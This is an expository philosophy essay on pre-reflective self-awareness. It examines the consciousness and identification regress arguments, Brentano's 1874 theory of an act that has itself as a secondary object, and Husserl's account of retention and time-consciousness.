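# Pre-reflective self-awareness and the argument that reflection presupposes it

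## The claim and the two regresses behind it

Many philosophers hold that people are aware of their own experiences while having them, even without attending to them or thinking about them. This awareness is called pre-reflective self-awareness, pre-reflective self-consciousness or inner awareness. The notion is most closely associated with phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre that describes experience from the standpoint of the person living through it. Its defenders also include analytic philosophers, post-war German philosophers of the Heidelberg School, and Buddhist thinkers such as Dharmakīrti. Most of these philosophers hold that nobody could reflect on an experience without first having been aware of it in this simpler way. Their main argument, a regress argument, is that self-awareness could never begin if all of it came from reflection. If they are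 right, no creature or system could introspect without already having the simpler awareness. But two different arguments are called "the regress", and they prove different things.

### A headache and a question

Suppose a woman has spent the afternoon absorbed in a novel. A friend asks whether she is all right, and she answers that she has had a headache since lunch. Her answer involves reflection, a further mental act that takes her own experience as its object. This report uses "introspection" to mean the same thing. By her account, she had the headache before she reflected on it. Philosophers dispute whether she was also aware of it all afternoon, while her attention was on the book.

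Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, use the similar case of a pain in the foot. They write that describing the pain on request means taking a perspective one order removed from it, whereas the earlier awareness was implicit and first-order. The headache case alone does not show that they are right. The woman may have been dimly aware of her headache throughout. It may have hurt all afternoon without her being aware of it as an experience until her friend spoke. Or nothing may have hurt until then, and she may be inferring "since lunch" from having read the same page four times.

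Lang and Viertbauer (2022), in *Self-Consciousness Explained*, find several meanings of "pre-reflective" in the literature. It can mean that the awareness comes before reflection in time, and so does not depend on any concurrent reflection. It can also mean that the awareness makes reflection possible. The second meaning is best left out of the definition, because including it would assume what the regress arguments are supposed to prove.

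"Conscious" is ambiguous too. It can describe a person who is conscious *of* something, such as a tree or a noise, or a mental state that is simply conscious, as a felt pain is and a forgotten belief is not. The philosopher Fred Dretske denied that a conscious headache must be a headache someone is conscious of. In his view, experiences are states we are conscious *with*. A headache makes a person conscious of something going on in her head, but it does not follow that she is conscious of the headache.

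Phenomenologists think there is a link between the two, but they deny that it is object-awareness, in which something is presented to the subject as separate from her. On their account, she is aware of the headache in living through it, and it becomes an object only when she reflects on it.

The word "self" is also ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* distinguishes weak self-consciousness, which is awareness of a state that happens to be one's own, from strong self-consciousness, which is awareness of oneself. For example, being aware of a headache is weak self-consciousness, while being aware that *I* am the one who has it is strong. One of the two regresses concerns the weak kind and the other the strong.

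### Three claims

Defenders of pre-reflective self-awareness usually assert three things together:

- The existence claim: some experiences involve pre-reflective self-awareness.
- The dependence claim: a person can reflect on an experience only because she was already pre-reflectively aware of it.
- The universality claim: every conscious experience involves pre-reflective self-awareness.

Since people have experiences and reflect on them, the existence claim follows from either the dependence claim or the universality claim. But those two claims do not follow from each other. Someone could hold that reflection always needs a prior awareness to work on, while allowing that experiences nobody reflects on lack such awareness. It is also possible to hold that every experience includes an awareness of itself, but that reflection reaches experiences in some other way and does not use this awareness.

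The two claims tend to appear together in the literature. Gallagher and Zahavi state the dependence claim and in the next sentence report that phenomenologists agree almost unanimously on universality. Philosophers outside that tradition agree much less. Stoljar, in *Is There a Persuasive Argument for an Inner Awareness Theory of Consciousness?*, examined the main arguments for a view close to the universality claim, that a person is in a conscious state only if she is aware of being in it, and found none of them persuasive.

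### When a regress is a problem

An infinite regress is a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. Such a series is not in itself a problem. For example, every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many natural numbers, and few people find this objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* covers several ways in which a regress can count against a theory, and two of them matter here.

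The simpler objection to a regress is that we may have independent reason to think that the things in question are finite in number. There can be infinitely many numbers, but a theory that requires infinitely many simultaneous mental states in one person for every headache is implausible.

The other has to do with explanation. Suppose Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who had borrowed it from Craig, who had borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each loan makes sense, but nobody in the chain ever had sugar of their own, so we still can't explain why there is a bag in Anne's kitchen. Ricki Bliss, writing about chains of things that each depend on the next for their existence, argues that such a chain does explain each member, and that it fails only if we wanted to know why there are any members at all. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help much with consciousness, because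 a theory of consciousness normally tries to say what makes any state conscious in the first place, and the endless chain leaves that question open.

The regress depends on whether a mental state must itself be conscious to make another one conscious. The philosopher Bob Hale calls an explanation transmissive when one thing explains why another has a feature by having that feature itself. If a second mental state can make a headache conscious only by being conscious, the explanation is transmissive and the regress follows. If the second state does it in some other way, for instance by representing the headache, the explanation doesn't require it to be conscious, and the chain may stop.

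Both arguments below are against reflection theory, the view that all self-awareness comes from one mental act being directed at another, or at the self. They fit one of Wieland's general schemas for regress arguments, in which a proposed solution to a problem works only if someone first solves another problem of the same sort, so the original problem never gets solved.

### The consciousness regress

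This argument asks how a state such as the headache comes to be conscious.

1. Some of a person's mental states are conscious.
2. A state is conscious only if the person is aware of it.
3. A person is aware of a state only through a further state, not already in the series, that has the earlier state as its object.
4. The further state can make her aware of the earlier one only if it is conscious itself.
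5. So a conscious headache needs a conscious awareness of the headache, which needs a conscious awareness of that awareness, and so on without end.
6. Nobody has such an endless series of states, and if someone did, it would still not explain how any of them came to be conscious.
7. Therefore premise 2, 3 or 4 is false.

Aristotle already had a version of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) records. The phrase "not already in the series" in premise 3 excludes a loop in which two states make each other conscious. Without this phrase, the premises would not generate a regress.

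The argument leaves a choice among three denials and gives no reason to prefer one. Defenders of pre-reflective self-awareness keep premises 2 and 4 and deny premise 3. It follows that a person is aware of *at least one* of their states without the help of a further state. It doesn't follow that this is true of every conscious state, because premise 3 is about all awareness of one's states, and denying it implies only that it fails in some cases. The argument allows that the headache is conscious because of a second state, which is conscious through itself alone. There would then be no regress, even though the headache had no built-in awareness of its own.

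### The identification regress

The other argument is about how the woman knows that she is the one who has the headache, and it assumes that the headache is conscious.

In *Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness*, Zahavi introduces the problem with a story from the physicist Ernst Mach. Tired after a night of travel, Mach stepped onto a streetcar, saw an unkempt, bookish man getting on at the other end, and thought what a shabby pedagogue he was. Then he realised that he was looking into a mirror. Until then, Mach had been looking at himself without knowing it, so he lacked self-consciousness in the relevant sense. To get from "that man is shabby" to "I am shabby", he had to identify the man as himself, which required him to know something about himself already, such as that he had just raised his hand, as the man in the mirror had.

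Now suppose that all self-knowledge worked like this.

1. A person sometimes knows something about herself as herself, for instance that she has a headache.
2. All such knowledge rests on identification: she knows that some object has a headache, and that this object is she.
3. To identify an object as herself, she must find some feature in it that she already knows herself to have.
4. That earlier knowledge is also knowledge about herself, so by premise 2 it rests on another identification, which by premise 3 needs knowledge that is earlier still, and so on without end.
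5. Nobody can come to know anything if each piece of knowledge has to wait for another of the same kind.
6. Therefore, if premises 1 and 3 are true, premise 2 is false: some self-knowledge does not rest on identification.

The argument's best-known form is Sydney Shoemaker's, from 1968. Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, restates it as a dilemma, which makes it stronger. Take the knowledge that the woman needs to have before she can identify anything as herself. If it does not rest on identification, premise 2 is already false. If it does, the same question comes up again and premise 2 has explained nothing. On this reading very little depends on what one thinks about infinity. (The Heidelberg School's charge that reflection theory is circular is a close relative, but a separate objection.)

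### What follows from each

The consciousness regress is about what makes mental states conscious, while the identification regress is about the knowledge that people express with the word "I". A creature could satisfy the conclusion of one without satisfying that of the other. Gallagher and Zahavi think that many animals are pre-reflectively aware of their experiences but lack the cognitive resources to ascribe those experiences to themselves. If so, a dog with a headache is pre-reflectively aware of it but has no "I"-knowledge, so the identification regress doesn't apply to the dog.

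The converse case matters more for the dependence claim. Suppose the woman knows that she has a headache without having identified anyone as herself. From this we can infer something about her knowledge when she answers her friend, but not whether she was aware of her headache an hour earlier.

Zahavi draws the stronger conclusion. He argues that reflection must recognise the experience it finds as belonging to the one who reflects, that this requires prior familiarity with oneself, and that this familiarity must be a non-objectifying, pre-reflective self-consciousness. Schear objects that the regress discredits only a picture of reflection in which an identification must always bridge a gap between a person and her states, and that giving up this picture removes both the regress and the need to add a second kind of self-consciousness underneath. Schear is right about the argument in its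 numbered form. To reach the dependence claim, it needs the further premise that only an earlier awareness of the experience could supply knowledge without identification. The regress does not establish that premise, though it may well be true.

The regresses come even less close to establishing the universality claim. Premise 2 of the consciousness regress, that a person is aware of each of her conscious states, is already very close to that claim. Anyone who accepts the premise has therefore granted most of the claim before the regress starts, and the rest of the argument only concerns what form the awareness takes. Those who side with Dretske will reject the premise, and the regress gives them no reason to reconsider. The identification regress applies only where a person knows something about herself, so it doesn't cover a headache that she never thinks about. A defender could reply that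 she could have thought about the headache, so it must have been ready for reflection all along. But this readiness might be no more than her ability to think about it.

### Ways out

There are at least four ways to stop the consciousness regress:

- An unconscious last member (denying premise 4): a second state makes the headache conscious without being conscious itself, which is the answer of higher-order theory, the theory that a mental state is conscious because a distinct state represents it.
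- A state aware of itself (denying premise 3): the headache includes an awareness of itself, either as its own object or in some way that is not object-awareness.
- No awareness at all (denying premise 2): a conscious state makes the person aware of her body or her surroundings, and she need not be aware of the state.
- A mere capacity (weakening premise 2): a state is conscious if the person is *able* to become aware of it, whether or not she does.

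For the identification regress there is one direct way out, and another that blocks the step from its conclusion to pre-reflective awareness:

- Self-knowledge without identification (denying premise 2): some sources of information, memory of one's own past experiences perhaps among them, only ever concern the person who has them, so that she has nobody to pick out.
- A capacity in place of actual awareness: what makes the headache hers in the relevant sense is that she can think of it as hers at once when the occasion arises, a view that Schear proposes and that resembles both Kant's remark that the "I think" must be *able* to accompany all my representations and the rationalist theory that Stoljar, in *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, contrasts with the view that people are acquainted with their conscious states whenever they are in them.

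## Brentano, 1874, and the act that has itself as an object

The consciousness regress goes back to a question in Aristotle's *De Anima*. Aristotle observes that we perceive that we see and hear, and asks which sense we perceive this with. Sight perceives colour, and the seeing of a green leaf is not itself green, so sight seems to be the wrong sense. Textor, in *Brentano on Consciousness*, finds two difficulties in Aristotle's text with positing a further sense instead. To perceive someone's seeing of green, the further sense would have to perceive the green as well, so two senses would have the same object. The same question also arises for the further sense. Either a third sense perceives its activity, and so on without end, or some sense in the series perceives itself. Aristotle concludes that if we have to admit a self-perceiving sense somewhere, we should admit it at the start.

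This last step addresses the gap noted earlier, that the regress would also stop if the second state, but not the first, were aware of itself. Aristotle answers that there is no advantage in attributing self-awareness to the second state instead of the first. This is a point about economy, and someone with a reason to treat the two states differently can resist it. Thomas Aquinas had such a reason, because he thought that the senses, being bodily, cannot act on themselves, whereas the intellect can.

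Franz Brentano, the philosopher and psychologist who later taught Husserl, at first argued that we have an extra inner sense whose objects are our sensations. He defended this view in an 1867 book on Aristotle's psychology but gave it up in 1874.

### An argument for unconscious mental states

Brentano, in *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte* (1874, *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*), holds that every mental act is conscious. A mental act here is any mental occurrence that has an object, such as seeing, remembering or loving, and it is conscious if the person is aware of it. He did not think this was true by definition. Antonelli (2021) points out in *Consciousness and Intentionality in Franz Brentano* that Brentano found an unconscious act of consciousness no more contradictory than a case of seeing that nobody sees. So he had to answer the arguments for unconscious mental acts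 one by one, ending with the regress argument.

Brentano's example is hearing a tone. He calls the hearing a presentation (*Vorstellung*) of the tone, meaning an act of having the tone before the mind.

1. A woman hears a tone.
2. If every mental act is conscious, she also has a presentation of her hearing.
3. That presentation is a mental act too, so she has a presentation of it as well, and so on.
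4. The series either never ends or ends with an act of which she is not conscious.
5. Nobody has infinitely many mental acts whenever she hears a tone.
6. Therefore some mental acts are unconscious.

The endless series would also get more complicated with each step. The woman has the tone before her mind once when she hears it, again in the presentation of her hearing, and a third time in the presentation of that presentation. Brentano mentions William Hamilton's estimate that the mind can take in at least six impressions at once, and remarks that it would be absurd to suppose the mind could take in infinitely many.

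This is nearly the same regress as before, but Brentano's opponents use it to argue that people are not always aware of their mental states.

Brentano first rejects a simple solution he finds in Alexander Bain and John Stuart Mill, that the tone and the hearing are the same thing, so whoever hears the tone already has the hearing as her object. He replies that we can tell from experience that a tone is different from the hearing of it. The solution also fails for memory. If the woman remembers hearing a tone yesterday, the hearing is past and the remembering is present, so they can't be the same thing, and we still have to ask how she is aware of remembering.

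### One act with two objects

For Brentano, the number of presentations someone has when she hears a tone and is aware of hearing it depends on how we count them. She has two if we count by objects, because she is aware of both the tone and the hearing, but he thinks she has only one if we count by acts. The regress starts only if every new object needs a new act.

Brentano calls the tone the primary object of the hearing and the hearing itself the secondary object. Both are present at the same time, but the tone comes first in the sense that it is at least conceivable for someone to be aware of the tone without being aware of the hearing, while being aware of the hearing without the tone would be a contradiction. The hearing has the tone as its object and also has itself as an object "on the side", a phrase he borrows from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*.

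Similarly, the primary object in the headache example is the quality the woman feels in her head, and the secondary object is her feeling of it. Dretske would accept only that she is conscious of something going on in her head. Brentano adds that, through that same feeling, she is also conscious of the feeling itself.

To explain how one simple act can have two objects, Textor compares it to the word "these", which can pick out several things at once even though it has no parts that refer separately. An act can likewise have several objects without being made up of smaller acts.

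Brentano can now answer the question that seemed to force a third level, whether the woman is also conscious of her consciousness of hearing. He thinks most people would be inclined to say yes until someone told them that this required a presentation of a presentation of a presentation. In his view they are right to say yes, and no third presentation is needed. She is aware of the whole act in which she hears the tone, which includes that awareness, so the series ends with its second member.

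Brentano's use of the word "object" has caused much disagreement. Husserl rejected the secondary object because he thought that we do not ordinarily experience our own acts as objects, while Uriah Kriegel has recently built a self-representational theory on the idea. Antonelli thinks that both the idea's critics and those who have revived it read too much into the word, and that for Brentano, being conscious of one's own act is simply living through it.

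### The duplication argument

There is no regress if the hearing and the awareness of it are one act, but an unconscious act at the end of the series would also stop the regress. So avoiding the regress is not by itself a reason to think that the hearing and the awareness are one act.

Some readers, among them David Woodruff Smith, take the regress itself to be Brentano's reason. Textor disagrees, and thinks that Brentano treats the regress only as an obstacle to the view that every mental act is conscious. His positive argument comes from Aristotle's other difficulty, about two senses having the same object:

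1. Sometimes a person hears a tone and is aware of hearing it.
2. Suppose that her hearing and her awareness of it are two acts.
3. Her awareness of hearing the tone takes in the tone as well as the hearing.
4. So she has the tone before her mind twice, once in each act.
5. But she has it before her mind only once.
6. Therefore her hearing and her awareness of it are one act.

The order of Brentano's text supports Textor. Brentano states the regress, admits that it looks unanswerable, and then starts again from the fact that we are sometimes conscious of a mental act while we have it. He uses the doubled tone to argue from this fact to the single act, and only then returns to the regress to show that it no longer arises.

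The duplication argument also assumes less than the regress argument. Fréchette (2018) compares the two in a review of Textor's book *Brentano's Mind*. The duplication argument needs only the premise that a person who perceives something sometimes also perceives her perceiving, whereas the regress argument needs the premise that this always happens, which an opponent can simply deny.

Brentano offers little support for premise 3 beyond calling it evident. Textor grants that it needs more, because opponents hold that awareness of an act gives access only to the act. Still, the premise seems plausible, since it is hard to see how the woman could be aware of hearing a C, as opposed to an F, if she weren't aware of the C at all.

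Premise 5 is weaker than it looks, because two acts can have the same object without the person experiencing two objects. Someone who looks at a coin while turning it over in her fingers is aware of its roundness by both sight and touch, but she experiences only one coin. The awareness of hearing a tone might also be a thought, and thinking about a C while hearing it does not make it sound again. A higher-order theorist can therefore say that the tone is an object of both the hearing and the awareness of hearing, and that we should still expect to hear it only once, as we do.

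Fréchette has different objections, including one to Textor's explanation of why the tone isn't presented twice. Textor relies on a distinction in Brentano's later lectures between the tone and the "heard tone", which is the correlate of the hearing and exists whenever the hearing does, even in a hallucination. On Textor's account, the hearing is directed at the tone, and the awareness at the heard tone. Fréchette replies that a correlate is not something an act is directed at. Poverty may be correlated with crime without being about crime.

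Fréchette also doubts Textor's claim that the hearing and the awareness of it are one thing under two descriptions. Brentano gave the tone priority over the hearing, and Fréchette thinks a difference in description alone cannot account for this. Brentano's phrase "on the side" seems to me to support this doubt, because it describes how the act is related to itself and not just how we describe the act.

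Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the cases it starts from, in which a person is aware of hearing. It therefore supports the existence claim but leaves the universality claim open. To defend universality, Brentano relies on his replies to the arguments for unconscious acts and on a further argument about intensity. He says that the awareness of a hearing is always exactly as strong as the hearing, so any hearing, however faint, must come with an equally strong awareness of it. But he establishes this equality only for *conscious* presentations, by appeal to inner perception. To extend it to every presentation, he has to assume that none are unconscious, which is what he wanted to prove.

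### Why inner perception cannot become observation

Brentano thought that psychology rests on inner perception, people's awareness of their own mental acts as they occur. He also thought that inner perception can never become inner observation. To observe something is to turn one's full attention to it, as one does with a tone to catch its pitch. Someone who tries this with her own anger finds that it has already cooled. In *Husserl's reception of Brentano's inner consciousness*, Nobili quotes Brentano's account of people who tried and ended up with "a swarm of confused ideas and a headache".

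The theory of the two objects is supposed to explain this. We can observe something only as a primary object, and the hearing is only a secondary object of itself. If the woman's awareness of her hearing became an observation, it would have to observe itself, and Brentano notes that even the defenders of inner observation don't think that possible.

This shows that the awareness built into the hearing can't be an observation of it, but leaves open whether another act could observe the hearing while it goes on. Brentano considers a second, simultaneous act with the hearing as its primary object. He dismisses it because the built-in awareness is not such an act, but that doesn't rule out a separate one. He might have appealed to duplication instead, since the second act would bring the tone before the mind again, but then his case would be no stronger than premise 5. Textor (2015), in *Inner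 Perception Can Never Become Inner Observation*, also finds the 1874 arguments wanting, and thinks that Brentano's account of noticing offers a better one.

That account comes from Brentano's later lectures on descriptive psychology. In *Consciousness and Intentionality in Anton Marty's Lecture on Descriptive Psychology*, Fisette quotes Brentano's example of a man who looks at the blue sky and sees a lark without noticing it. The man also experiences seeing the lark, without noticing that he sees it. If he then notices the lark, he notices at the same time that he sees it. So a person can be wholly absorbed in what she perceives and still be aware of perceiving it, because this secondary awareness doesn't require noticing.

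In 1874 Brentano held that reflection is memory. A person can't observe her present hearing, but a moment later she can remember it and attend to it as a primary object, while being aware of the remembering on the side. When the woman with the novel tells her friend about her headache, she is attending to what she has just felt. On this view, everything psychologists find out by carefully studying their own experience comes from memory, which Brentano knew was fallible, and not from inner perception, which he thought was infallible.

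Brentano also uses this account of reflection to argue for the dependence claim, in a long footnote on Aquinas. Aquinas held that we become aware of a thought only in a later thought. Brentano objects that the later thought would then be a memory, and that it would be strange to remember something we were not aware of when it was present. In the lectures he goes further and holds that a person can notice an experience only if she was already implicitly conscious of it.

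The objection to Aquinas has some force, but it isn't decisive. The woman may remember the throbbing in her head, which she was conscious of at the time, and conclude that she must have been feeling it. She would then have a memory of the primary object and a belief about the act, and neither would require her to have been aware of the act earlier. To rule this out, Brentano would have to show that she remembers the feeling itself directly.

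### Does the regress return inside the act?

Suppose that Brentano is right and there is only one act. The act has itself as an object, and being aware of itself is part of what it is. So it seems that a full awareness of the act must include that awareness too. Let *h* be the hearing and *t* the tone:

- *h* presents *t* and *h*.
- *h* presents *t* and [*h*, which presents *t* and *h*].
- *h* presents *t* and [*h*, which presents *t* and (*h*, which presents *t* and *h*)].

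And so on. Each line spells out the last *h* of the line before, and there is always another *h* to spell out.

Marchesi (2019), in *Brentanian Inner Consciousness and the Infinite Regress Problem*, distinguishes an external regress, in which each act needs another, from an internal one. Brentano's single act removes the external regress. But Marchesi considers the "fusion thesis" the most plausible reading of Brentano, who himself writes of a "fusion" of the awareness with its object, and on this reading the internal regress is inherent in the theory. Several members of the Heidelberg School and their successors have made similar charges.

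Anton Marty, a student of Brentano's who lectured on his psychology in Prague, answered that the series ends with its second term. Fisette explains that Marty relied on the unity of consciousness. A person's awareness of the tone and her awareness of hearing it are parts that depend on the whole to which they belong, unlike the trees of a forest, which could each exist without the forest. This is a good answer to the external regress but a weaker one to the internal regress, which concerns what the whole contains, even if there is only a single whole.

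Textor's reply is more to the point. On his reading, as Fréchette reports it, the woman is aware of the tone and the hearing *jointly*, much as someone who says "We will be late" refers to a group that includes her without having to refer to herself separately. The regress would return only if the woman were also aware of her awareness of hearing in particular. In *A Relation 'that relates itself to itself', Some Regress Threats*, Textor similarly replies to Ulrich Pothast, one of the Heidelberg critics, that Brentano never held that the awareness presents itself *as* a presentation of itself.

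Brentano took a similar line in a 1911 appendix. He wrote that the secondary object is the whole mental activity, or strictly speaking the person engaged in it, and not any single one of the act's references to its objects. If it were a single reference, there would have to be a third reference to the second, a fourth to the third, and so on. He said he had already made this point in 1874, and he had, when he wrote that the awareness is of the whole act.

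However, another sentence from 1874 favours the critics. Brentano writes that we grasp the act in its double character, as having the tone for its content and as being "at the same time present to itself as content". This is very close to the view that Textor says Brentano didn't hold.

I think the internal regress can still be stopped. In the three lines above, the description grows, but the list of *objects* stays at two, the tone and the act. Similarly, a map of England on a table in London would have to include a smaller map of itself, and a smaller one on that, and so on, if it had to show everything in England in full detail. But a dot marking the map's own position shows the map once, without starting a regress.

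As Antonelli reads him, Brentano thought that our awareness of our own acts is always complete, which suggests that the woman's awareness of her hearing is like the detailed map rather than the dot. But he also thought that a person can hear a chord, and be aware of hearing it, without distinguishing the notes. All the notes are part of what the person hears, and none needs a separate awareness. If the woman's awareness of the whole act includes itself the way hearing a chord includes each note, it can be complete without representing each level separately.

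This solution best protects the single act from the internal regress, but it weakens the duplication argument, which is the best argument that there is only one act. Brentano appealed to inner experience to show that the tone is not presented twice. If a person can be aware of things she doesn't distinguish, there might be a second presentation of the tone that she has failed to tell apart from the first.

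One can also ask why having itself among its objects should make an act conscious. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is about itself, but it isn't conscious of anything.

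## Husserl, 1900 to 1917, and awareness of experience in time

Brentano held that when a woman hears a tone, her hearing has itself as a secondary object. Husserl rejected this in the *Logische Untersuchungen* (*Logical Investigations*) of 1900–1901. In his view, the woman perceives the tone but lives through her hearing without perceiving it. *Consciousness lived through* (Nobili, 2024) quotes Husserl on this point: "To be lived is not to be objective."

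"Living through" translates *erleben*, the verb from which Husserl's word for an experience, *Erlebnis*, derives. He means that the hearing is conscious but does not appear to her until she reflects on it.

Husserl's main complaint against Brentano was that experience reveals no constant inner perception. He suspected that Brentano was wrong to treat consciousness as a kind of knowing. Zahavi (2004), in *Time and Consciousness in the Bernau Manuscripts*, points out that the complaint is unfair if Husserl thought Brentano meant constant observation, which Brentano had ruled out. The complaint still counts against the claim that people are constantly aware of their experiences as objects of some sort.

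The hearing is not an object in the background either. When a refrigerator hums and no one in the kitchen attends to it, the hum is an unnoticed object. Zahavi, in *Inner Time-Consciousness and Pre-reflective Self-awareness*, quotes lectures on logic in which Husserl warns against confusing the background presence of such an object with the way a person lives through an experience.

So far this mostly describes what awareness of an experience is not. Dretske could agree that people live through their hearing without perceiving it, and still hold that they aren't aware of it at all. Husserl's account of what this awareness is came out of his work on time.

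### Three notes

Husserl lectured on time in the winter of 1904–05 and added to the material until 1910. Martin Heidegger edited it for publication as *Vorlesungen zur Phänomenologie des inneren Zeitbewußtseins* (Husserl, 1928). In it, Husserl asks how anyone can hear a melody.

Suppose a woman hears the notes C, D and E in turn. By the time D sounds, C has stopped. If she were conscious only of the current note, she would never hear a melody, and if C went on sounding in her mind, she would hear a chord. Husserl thinks the natural answer, that she hears D and remembers C, doesn't fully explain this, because a single note takes time too. When she hears the end of a long C, its beginning is already over, so even hearing one note involves being conscious of something past.

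He therefore distinguishes three components in her consciousness at any moment. The primal impression is her consciousness of what is sounding now. Retention is her consciousness of what has just sounded, *as* just past. Protention is a more or less vague anticipation of what is about to come. Zahavi (1998), in *Self-Awareness and Affection*, works through the three notes:

- While C sounds, the woman has a primal impression of C.
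- While D sounds, she has a primal impression of D and a retention of C.
- While E sounds, she has a primal impression of E, a retention of D, and a retention of her earlier retention of C.

A protention of what comes next accompanies each step. The nesting at the last step also preserves the order of the notes, because C lies one retention further back than D.

Zahavi quotes the Husserl scholar John Brough, who says that retention "presents the absent in its absence". This distinguishes it from an echo, which would be a present sound. Retention also differs from ordinary remembering. The woman's retention of C is part of hearing D, whereas if she recalls the melody tomorrow, she will go through it again in a new act. Retentions soon fade, and Husserl compares them to the tail of a comet.

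### Retaining the hearing

When D sounds, C is just past, and so is the woman's hearing of C. Husserl holds that she retains both. Let P(C) be her primal impression of C, and let R stand for retention:

- While C sounds: P(C)
- While D sounds: P(D) and R(P(C))
- While E sounds: P(E), R(P(D)) and R(R(P(C)))

The note C is still present at the last step, as the object of the original impression. Husserl compares this to remembering how a thing looked, which also brings the thing back to mind.

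Retention is therefore directed both towards the notes and back along the hearing of them. Husserl calls the first direction "transverse intentionality" and the second "longitudinal intentionality", where "intentionality" is the philosophers' word for being of or about something. He thinks neither occurs without the other. If he is right, anyone who hears a melody is also aware, without any further act, of having been hearing it.

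But the listener might retain only the notes, in which case she would be conscious of C as just past without being conscious of her hearing of it. Husserl replies that in a slow melody we can attend to the note that has just gone, and also to the fact that our present consciousness of it is a "memory" of an earlier consciousness in which it was present. This is plausible, but it describes what people find when they reflect, and a sceptic can ask whether it was there before they reflected.

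### A flow that would need another flow

Husserl calls the continuous succession of impressions, retentions and protentions the flow. It gives rise to a regress of its own:

1. The woman is aware of her hearing as having gone on since the first note.
2. She can be aware of something as lasting only if it appears to her in a flow of impressions and retentions.
3. Her hearing is itself such a flow, so this flow has to appear in a flow.
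4. If it appears in a second flow, and she is aware of that one as lasting too, the second flow must appear in a third, and so on without end.

The consciousness regress was about how her hearing comes to be conscious at all. This one is about how she can be aware of it as *lasting*, which Brentano's single act doesn't explain. Nobili explains that Brentano later confined inner perception to the present instant because he feared endless complications if our awareness of our own acts reached into the past. This restriction avoids the regress by giving up premise 1.

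In 1917–18 Husserl also considered the possibility that the second flow is unconscious. He rejected it because he could not see why a series of unconscious contents should become conscious when something else apprehends it.

His own answer is that there is only one flow, which makes the woman aware of both the notes and the flow itself. Husserl writes that "the self-appearance of the flow does not require a second flow". Each phase retains the phase before it, which retained the one before that, so the present phase makes her aware of the whole stretch of hearing. He admits that the idea may look absurd at first. He adds that the flow isn't in time the way a note is. A note can hold steady or change, and a melody can speed up, but the flow can do none of these, and no lasting thing underlies it.

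This leaves a gap, because a phase can retain only earlier phases. Husserl himself says that the phases that appear are not identical with the phases in which they appear. Manfred Frank, of the Heidelberg School, objects that each phase would then start out unconscious and become conscious only a moment later, when the next phase retained it.

Husserl anticipated this objection. He calls it absurd to speak of an unconscious content that becomes conscious only afterwards. For him, each phase of an experience is conscious as it occurs, through primal consciousness (*Urbewußtsein*), which is not an act directed at the phase. If it were, we would have to ask what made that act conscious, and the regress would start again.

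So primal consciousness stops the regress, and it is the 1900 idea of living through an experience under another name. Retention only extends this awareness over time. Husserl believes in primal consciousness mainly because, he argues, nobody could retain an unconscious content. This is less obvious than he thinks. Someone absorbed in a book may realise on the fourth stroke of a clock that it has already struck three times. Husserl would say that she was conscious of the earlier strokes and has retained them. But perhaps her brain merely registered them, and she became conscious of them only at the fourth. It is hard to see how she could tell which had happened. Even if she was conscious of the strokes all along, it doesn't follow that she was aware of *hearing* them.

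Konrad Cramer, another member of the Heidelberg School, asks what appears when the flow appears to itself. The only possible answer seems to be a flow that appears to itself, which is circular. Zahavi replies that circularity is a problem only for theories that try to explain self-awareness in terms of something simpler, which Husserl's does not. This is a fair reply, but it means that Husserl describes how self-awareness extends through time without explaining why self-awareness exists.

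### Reflection comes late

Husserl's account of time gives him a new argument for the dependence claim, that a person can reflect on an experience only because she was already aware of it. Suppose that the woman starts to reflect on her hearing while E sounds. By then, her hearing of C and D is over. Husserl argues that she could not reflect on it if she had retained nothing of it. But she finds a hearing that was under way before she turned to it. He concludes that people can make their own consciousness an object only because of retention. If he is right, the same holds for any animal or machine that reflects.

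Husserl's account improves on Brentano's argument against Aquinas, which left open the possibility that the woman remembers only the tone and infers that she heard it. Husserl leaves hardly any room for such an inference, because she notices the hearing while it is still going on. An opponent can still insist that she retains only the notes, so the argument depends on the claim that she retains the hearing too.

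Retention also extends only a short way into the past. The woman who told her friend that she had had a headache since lunch could have retained only its last few moments, and she had to rely on ordinary memory for the earlier part of the afternoon. At most, then, this argument shows that she was aware of her headache just before she began to reflect on it.

Husserl also argues from motivation. He thinks that a person turns to something only if it is already affecting her, so an experience she was not aware of could never prompt her to reflect on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same reason. But her friend's question prompted the woman to think about her headache, and it would have done so whether or not she had been aware of the headache before. Zahavi notes that Husserl says little about why we reflect on some experiences and not others, and that he sometimes treats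 reflection as an expression of our freedom, in which case it may be a mistake to look for a sufficient reason.

### Are experiences objects before reflection?

Brough and Robert Sokolowski find three levels in Husserl's account: the melody, the hearing of it, and the flow. In their reading, the hearing is already an object in the woman's inner time before she reflects on it, and the flow makes her aware of it. Zahavi thinks that before reflection there are only the melody and the flow. He identifies the flow with the awareness that belongs to her hearing, and thinks the hearing becomes an object with a beginning and an end only when she reflects.

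Zahavi has a strong philosophical case against the three-level account. On that account, someone who reflects on seeing an orchard in bloom is aware of the orchard, of her seeing as an object of reflection, of her reflecting as an unnoticed object, and of the flow as it appears to itself. Zahavi can find no difference in experience between the last two. And if the flow can be aware of itself without being an object, there seems to be no reason why the same shouldn't be true of an act such as seeing or hearing.

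The texts favour Zahavi's opponents. In the published lectures, Husserl counts acts of wishing and willing among the contents that last and have their own time, though Zahavi can cite other passages for his side. Husserl's Bernau manuscripts of 1917–18 are clearer. In one, he holds that every perception is an object in inner time, and in others he brings back Brentano's secondary object. Zahavi earlier thought the texts allowed either reading, but he concedes that some of these manuscripts unequivocally support his opponents' reading. He concludes that Husserl had several conflicting theories, and that the one his opponents describe is wrong.

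In one of the manuscripts, Husserl considers whether a person's experiences constantly form into objects as she lives through them, so that reflection only directs her attention to them, or whether reflection turns them into objects for the first time. He chooses the former because he thinks that otherwise the stream of experience would be unconscious and reflection would have nothing to grasp. Zahavi replies that Husserl had forgotten his own insight of 1900, that an experience can be conscious without being an object. Zahavi agrees that reflection must find some unity in the stream, but sees no reason why it has to be the unity of an object.

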